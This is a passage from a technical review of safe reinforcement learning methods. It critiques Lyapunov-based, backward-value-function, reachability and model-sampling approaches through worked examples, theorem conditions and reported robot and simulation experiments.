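They then tested the policies on a larger map, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Across 100 tasks with random starts and goals, every method succeeded less often as the distance grew. The two Lyapunov methods still had higher success rates and lower harm than the others.

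Finally, Chow and colleagues put the a-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms, and ran it in an office. It made 12 trips five times each, about 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and past people. They report that it reliably avoided fixed obstacles and people. It wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped, and it sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. They did not report collision energy or test a rival policy on the robot. The policy had also finished training, so the trial provides no evidence about safety while a physical robot is still learning.

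### From "safe" to "near-safe"

The published version makes more modest claims than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, the agent must act only through "safe" policies, which the published version changes to "near-safe". "Guaranteeing" near-constraint satisfaction becomes "enforcing" it, and "safe learning" in the conclusion becomes "near-safe learning". The published version also states that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not account for function approximation errors.

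Setting those errors aside is not enough to guarantee that the two projections are safe at every update, although both versions still claim it is. In the example with S and M, every value is exact, yet a policy with five times the allowed harm passes the averaged test. a-projection can also fail with exact values, because its linear condition can accept an action that raises harm by three times the limit. Chow and colleagues say elsewhere that the errors from linearisation must be small, but they say this about the version of θ-projection that still has one condition per state.

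## Can the safety conditions be obtained without these linear programs?

Satija and colleagues objected to solving a linear program during policy evaluation, and they make two further complaints about the Lyapunov method. They say its theory requires the baseline to be close to an unknown optimal policy, which is true of the optimality theorems but not of the safety proof. They also say its versions for large problems rely on "a heuristic constant Lyapunov function for all states", but the constant is the auxiliary cost ε, and the Lyapunov function L still varies between states.

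Their alternative does not require choosing an auxiliary cost. It estimates how much harm the agent has done by the time it reaches a state, adds the harm still to come, and compares the total with the budget.

### Running the value function backwards

Let B(x) be the expected harm up to and including state x, given that the agent has reached x under its current policy π. Satija and colleagues call B the backward value function. To compute it, we need to know where the agent is likely to have come from. Let η(x) be the long-run share of time the policy spends in x, and P_π(x|y) the chance that it moves from y to x in one step. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the previous state was y is

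η(y) P_π(x|y) / η(x).

B then satisfies a Bellman equation that looks back one step instead of ahead:

B(x) = d(x) + Σ_y [η(y) P_π(x|y) / η(x)] B(y), with B(x0) = d(x0).

For the delivery robot, B is 0 at the dock, 1 in the hall and 1 + 2 = 3 in the crowd.

A learning algorithm can estimate B without η or the transition probabilities. After each step from y to x, it moves its estimate of B(x) towards d(x) + B(y). The data must come from the current policy, because B depends on how that policy reaches x.

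With Q_D(x, a) as the expected harm from taking action a at x and following the current policy afterwards, the new policy π' must satisfy

Σ_a π'(a|x) Q_D(x, a) + B(x) − d(x) ≤ d0 at every state x.

Both Q_D and B include the harm at x, so the formula subtracts d(x) once. Among the policies that meet this condition, the update picks the one with the highest expected return at each state.

### Safe on average, but not through every state

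In the three-state example, the agent goes from S to the hazard H with probability p and otherwise to the harmless state G. The budget is 0.4. The values below are for the baseline, which has p = 0.1.

| State | Harm so far, B | Harm to come, D | Harm at the state, d | B + D − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a run visits each state at most once, the last column gives the average total harm of the runs that pass through each state. Every run passes through S, so the condition at S is the same as the budget constraint. Every run through H causes one unit of harm whatever the agent does there, and one unit exceeds the budget. The baseline therefore fails the condition at H, even though it uses only a quarter of the budget.

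The same is true for every p above zero. If p is zero, the agent never reaches H, so η(H) is zero and B(H) is undefined. Satija and colleagues avoid this division by zero by assuming that every policy can get from any state to any other, which excludes p = 0. Taken literally, their method then accepts no policy in this example. If we apply the condition only to states the agent visits, the method accepts only p = 0, at a task cost of 6 instead of the optimal 4.4.

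The delivery robot's coin toss fails too. It averages one bump per delivery, which is the budget, but deliveries through the hall average two.

Satija and colleagues justify the condition by averaging its left side over the states the policy visits in the long run. In the three-state example, the agent spends 50% of its time at S, 5% at H and 45% at G, so the average is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.1, exactly the true harm. The condition is strict because it must hold at every state, although meeting the budget requires it to hold only on average. They acknowledge that it is generally stronger than the budget and that the final policy may therefore be suboptimal, but leave open the size of the gap.

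One could apply the condition only at S, where the agent makes a decision. The condition then becomes p ≤ 0.4, and a single update finds the optimal policy, which the Lyapunov update with a constant ε only approaches.

### How far the policy can move in one update

The condition uses the old policy's values for the past and the future. When the agent makes several decisions, both sets of values can be out of date as soon as the policy changes.

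Suppose the agent chooses twice between a quick route that causes one unit of harm and a slow, harmless one. It takes the quick route with probability p the first time and q the second, so its expected harm is p + q. The budget for expected harm is 1.2, and the baseline policy has p = q = 0.1.

The condition is p + 0.1 ≤ 1.2 at the first choice and 0.1 + q ≤ 1.2 at the second. Runs through either quick route average 1.1 units of harm, which is also within the limit. The conditions therefore allow p = q = 1, and this policy causes two units of harm even though every value in the calculation was exact.

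Theorem 3.1 of Satija and colleagues rules out such jumps. If the current policy π_k is feasible, so is the next one, provided that

D_TV(π_{k+1}‖π_k)(x) ≤ [d0 − D_{π_k}(x0)] / (2 D_max T²) at every state x,

where T is the length of a run and D_max is the greatest harm in one step. Here T = 4 and D_max = 1, so each probability may rise by at most 1/32.

| Rule for one update | New p and q | Expected harm |
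|---|---|---|
| Backward condition alone | 1 | 2 |
| Backward condition with the limit in Theorem 3.1 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Lyapunov condition with constant ε | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The Lyapunov update can move eight times as far as the theorem allows and still be provably safe. The backward method also gets stuck. After four updates at the largest permitted step, p and q are about 0.21, so runs through the first quick route average about 1.21 units of harm. The condition then fails on that route, where the agent has no decisions to make, even though the policy's expected harm is only 0.43.

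The proof of Theorem 3.1 uses only the limit on the step size. It shows that any policy within that limit of a feasible policy is also feasible, whether or not it meets the backward condition, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the backward value function.

The limit has the same form as the first part of Assumption 1 in the Lyapunov theory, but it uses the distance between successive policies instead of the distance to the optimal one. Satija and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it does make the limit enforceable, since the algorithm knows both policies. However, their safety guarantee depends on small steps, whereas in the Lyapunov method only optimality depends on the policies being close.

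They also prove that each policy's expected return is at least as high as the previous policy's (Theorem 3.2). The proof assumes that the current policy meets the backward condition built from its own values, so that the update can always leave the policy unchanged. The baseline in the three-state example is feasible but does not meet this condition, so feasibility alone is not enough for the theorem to apply.

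### Updates in closed form

With finitely many actions, an entropy term reduces the policy update to a search for a Lagrange multiplier, as in the Lyapunov method. If the algorithm considers only deterministic policies, the update is even simpler, because the algorithm can discard every action for which Q_D(x, a) + B(x) − d(x) exceeds d0 and take the best of the rest. In the three-state example, this leaves only the slow action at S.

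For continuous actions, Satija and colleagues add a safety layer that corrects the mean μ_π(x) of a Gaussian policy. If g is the gradient of Q_D at that mean, the corrected mean is

μ = μ_π − λg, with λ = (Q_D(x, μ_π) + B(x) − d(x) − d0)₊ / gᵀg.

For example, if the budget is 10, past harm is 6, expected future harm is 5 and g = (2, 0), total harm exceeds the budget by 1. Then λ = 1/4, and the layer lowers the first component of the action by 0.5.

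This layer needs only the current policy and its critics, whereas the a-projection of Chow and colleagues needs a stored chain of earlier policies. It also treats the exploration noise as part of the environment. Q_D takes the mean as its input, so it already averages over the noise.

### Results with neural networks

Satija and colleagues compared their backward method with the Lyapunov method on a 12-by-12 grid with pits in about 30% of the cells. Each run lasts at most 200 steps, and the budget of 20 allows two pits at a cost of 10 each. Across 20 random seeds, the backward method kept to the budget better but earned a lower return.

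They also tested both methods on three of the robot tasks that Chow and colleagues had used: HalfCheetah-Safe, Point-Circle and Point-Gather, with budgets of 50, 10 and 4. They ran each task with PPO and another policy gradient algorithm, A2C, using ten seeds each.

The backward method stayed within budget for most of training and complied with the constraint better than the Lyapunov method, especially with A2C. The exception was Point-Circle with PPO, where some runs ended in a good policy and others got stuck over budget. The paper shows the results as curves, with no table of scores.

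One would expect a stricter condition to improve compliance and lower the return. Testing whether the backward condition also makes better use of a given budget would require comparing returns at equal levels of harm.

The experiments do not test the theorems either. Every run started from a random policy, which was often over budget, so the algorithm needed a recovery step that only lowers harm. Applying Theorem 3.1's limit on policy updates would also have made learning on the grid impractically slow. Even from a policy that causes no harm, an update could change the action probabilities at a state by at most 20/(2 · 10 · 200²), or 1/40,000. Switching from one deterministic action to another requires a change of 1.

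Neither theorem applies with neural networks, because both assume exact values. The backward condition may be more sensitive to errors than the Lyapunov method, since it compares the sum of two learned estimates with a fixed number at every state. If the harm critic in the three-state example is 0.05 too low, the backward condition at S permits p = 0.45 after one update. With the same error, the Lyapunov method also ends at 0.45, but it takes several updates to exceed the budget, which leaves some time to notice. Satija and colleagues write that an agent cannot be completely safe without some prior knowledge of its environment.

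### A Lyapunov condition for the probability of danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) keeps the Lyapunov condition but drops the separate task. The agent instead learns which states let it avoid an unsafe set with probability at least 1 − α. Harm is the probability of ever entering that set, which the paper writes as an expected total using a flag that switches off after the first entry.

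Let V(x) be this chance under the current policy, and T(x) the expected number of steps before the agent enters the unsafe set or the run ends. The current safe set contains the states where V(x) ≤ α. Huh and Yang want all of them to remain safe after an update, not just one start state, so they set

ε = min over safe states x of [α − V(x)] / T(x).

Using the same ε at every state removes the need for an auxiliary-cost LP, though the tabular algorithm still solves a policy-update LP at each state. With exact values, the safe set can only grow. But because all states share ε, one safe state near the limit α restricts the update everywhere. If α = 0.2 and some safe state has V = 0.199 and T = 10, then ε is at most (0.2 − 0.199)/10 = 0.0001.

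A policy that avoids danger collects little data near the edge of the safe set, so Huh and Yang train a second policy that seeks the greatest danger the Lyapunov condition allows. In their example, five states lie in a row. Moving left from any of the first three is safe. The agent has never seen the last two, so it assumes they are certain to be unsafe. With α = 0.1, it can move right from the third state 10% of the time. If it returns safely often enough, the fourth state joins the safe set.

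For continuous problems, they replace the LPs with a Lagrange multiplier on the Lyapunov condition and train a network to output a multiplier for each state. They explain that a single multiplier on the worst state would not work, because approximation errors nearly always leave some state in violation and the multiplier would grow without bound.

The tabular version was tested on a double integrator, a simple system in which the agent controls acceleration. Training consisted of 100 updates, with a million steps before each. Averaged over 20 seeds, the version with exploration identified 44% of the truly safe states, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. All the methods met the safety target during training, so this test does not show that the Lyapunov condition made learning safer.

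On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the share of states wrongly classed as safe was 7.30% without the Lyapunov condition, 5.22% with it, and 4.10% with the exploratory policy added. In the last case, however, the researchers saved computing time by giving the condition zero weight for the policy that defines the safe set, so it restricted only the exploratory policy.

Huh and Yang concede that their guarantees "cannot be strictly satisfied" with estimated probabilities. They probably make this worse by training two critics to estimate the danger and using the lower estimate. This prevents overestimates but favours underestimates, which are the errors that make a policy unsafe.

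### Predicting violations before acting

Jeddi and colleagues left the update in safe DQN as it was, with its constant ε and an LP at each sampled state, and added two components. A Transformer, a network that weighs information from earlier time steps, gives the agent a memory. A set of prediction networks then estimates the probability P that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint. The agent chooses the actions that minimise

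λ_e · (mean of P) + λ_v · (standard deviation of P),

where the networks' disagreement supplies the standard deviation.

The paper reports λ_v = −2000, which, in the formula as printed, makes the agent seek out uncertain actions; a positive value would make it avoid them. Jeddi and colleagues justify weak caution here by writing that safe DQN already guarantees safety during exploration. But in their pseudocode, the agent carries out the actions this formula selects, not those of the policy that meets the Lyapunov condition. The L-induced policies therefore don't determine the agent's actions during training, so the safety proof would not cover training even if the critics were exact. The paper proves no new theorem that does, so its only evidence for safety early in training is the grid experiments.

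### Testing each policy on many possible models

Some recent work guarantees safety during learning without any condition at individual states. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original budget on the expected total and learn a model of the system. The next state is f(x, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown. The algorithm works as follows:

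1. Draw M possible versions of f from a Gaussian process.
2. Adjust each one so that it stays within the confidence bounds from the data so far.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected harm is within a slightly reduced budget under all M models.
4. Run that policy for one episode, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

In step 3, the policy must also visit states where the model is sufficiently uncertain. When no safe policy can do so, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the best safe policy it can find.

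With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs is within budget. The proof requires at least one of the M models to be within a small distance ζ of the true f everywhere, and the reduced budget covers the remaining error. Vignola and colleagues also prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is near-optimal among those the agent can reach by gradual changes that stay safe by some margin.

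These guarantees depend on considerable prior knowledge. The designer must supply an initial model and a bound R on the size and roughness of its error. At least one policy must also be safe, by a margin Δ, under every model the bound allows. This last condition replaces the Lyapunov method's feasible baseline and is stronger.

The required number of samples is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n[R²/2 + φ(ζ)])),

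where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if we ignore φ, the number rises quickly. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, four variables need 21 models and 45 variables need about 18 billion.

φ is hard to ignore, because ζ must be below σΔ/(√n T² C_max), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and C_max is the greatest harm in a step. For n = 4 variables, runs of T = 200 steps, σ = 0.1, Δ = 5 and C_max = 1, this limit is about six millionths. The square of the run length makes the requirement severe, as it does in Theorem 3.1 of Satija and colleagues. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case number of models can be large, but report that far fewer are enough in practice.

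The Gaussian-process version learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. Across five seeds, it stayed within budget at every iteration and reached near-optimal returns. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks.

They then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, with 60 control decisions a second and 45 numbers in each observation. Harm was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car began with a policy and model learned from recorded drives and, unlike the Fetch robot in the office trial, kept learning during the test. Over three seeds, it improved its reward and stayed safe throughout, while a version that used the average harm estimate incurred more harm. The theorem does not cover this result because the car used a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

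### Learning in one continuous run

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to restart the system after each episode. It also replaces the budget with a stricter requirement that the system satisfy its constraints at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process.

The controller plans a limited number of steps ahead. Its plan must obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model consistent with the data. Under at least one of those models, the plan should also reach a state where the dynamics are uncertain. The controller learns from the measurement if the system gets there, and can learn from the difference between the planned and actual paths if it ends up elsewhere.

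Prajapat and colleagues prove that this process is safe and that exploration ends in finite time. If they also assume that the model is already accurate inside the safe set, their reward-seeking version, SageDynX, ends with a nearly optimal policy. The proofs assume bounded noise, a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, and a backup controller that keeps the system in the safe set under every plausible model. The controller must also be able to steer the system between any two states in that set. Prajapat and colleagues suggest finding such a set by computing a common Lyapunov function for several sampled models, so the Lyapunov function is again used to certify states, as it was originally.

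SageDynX replans as soon as it has collected useful data, without first returning to the safe set, but it always keeps a safe way back. To make planning tractable, it checks a finite sample of models and restricts the policies to affine functions of the state. It was tested on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects.

This method needs no linear program for each state, but its controller has to solve nonlinear planning problems while the system is running. Vignola and colleagues cite the computation this kind of online planning requires as a reason to optimise a policy between episodes instead.
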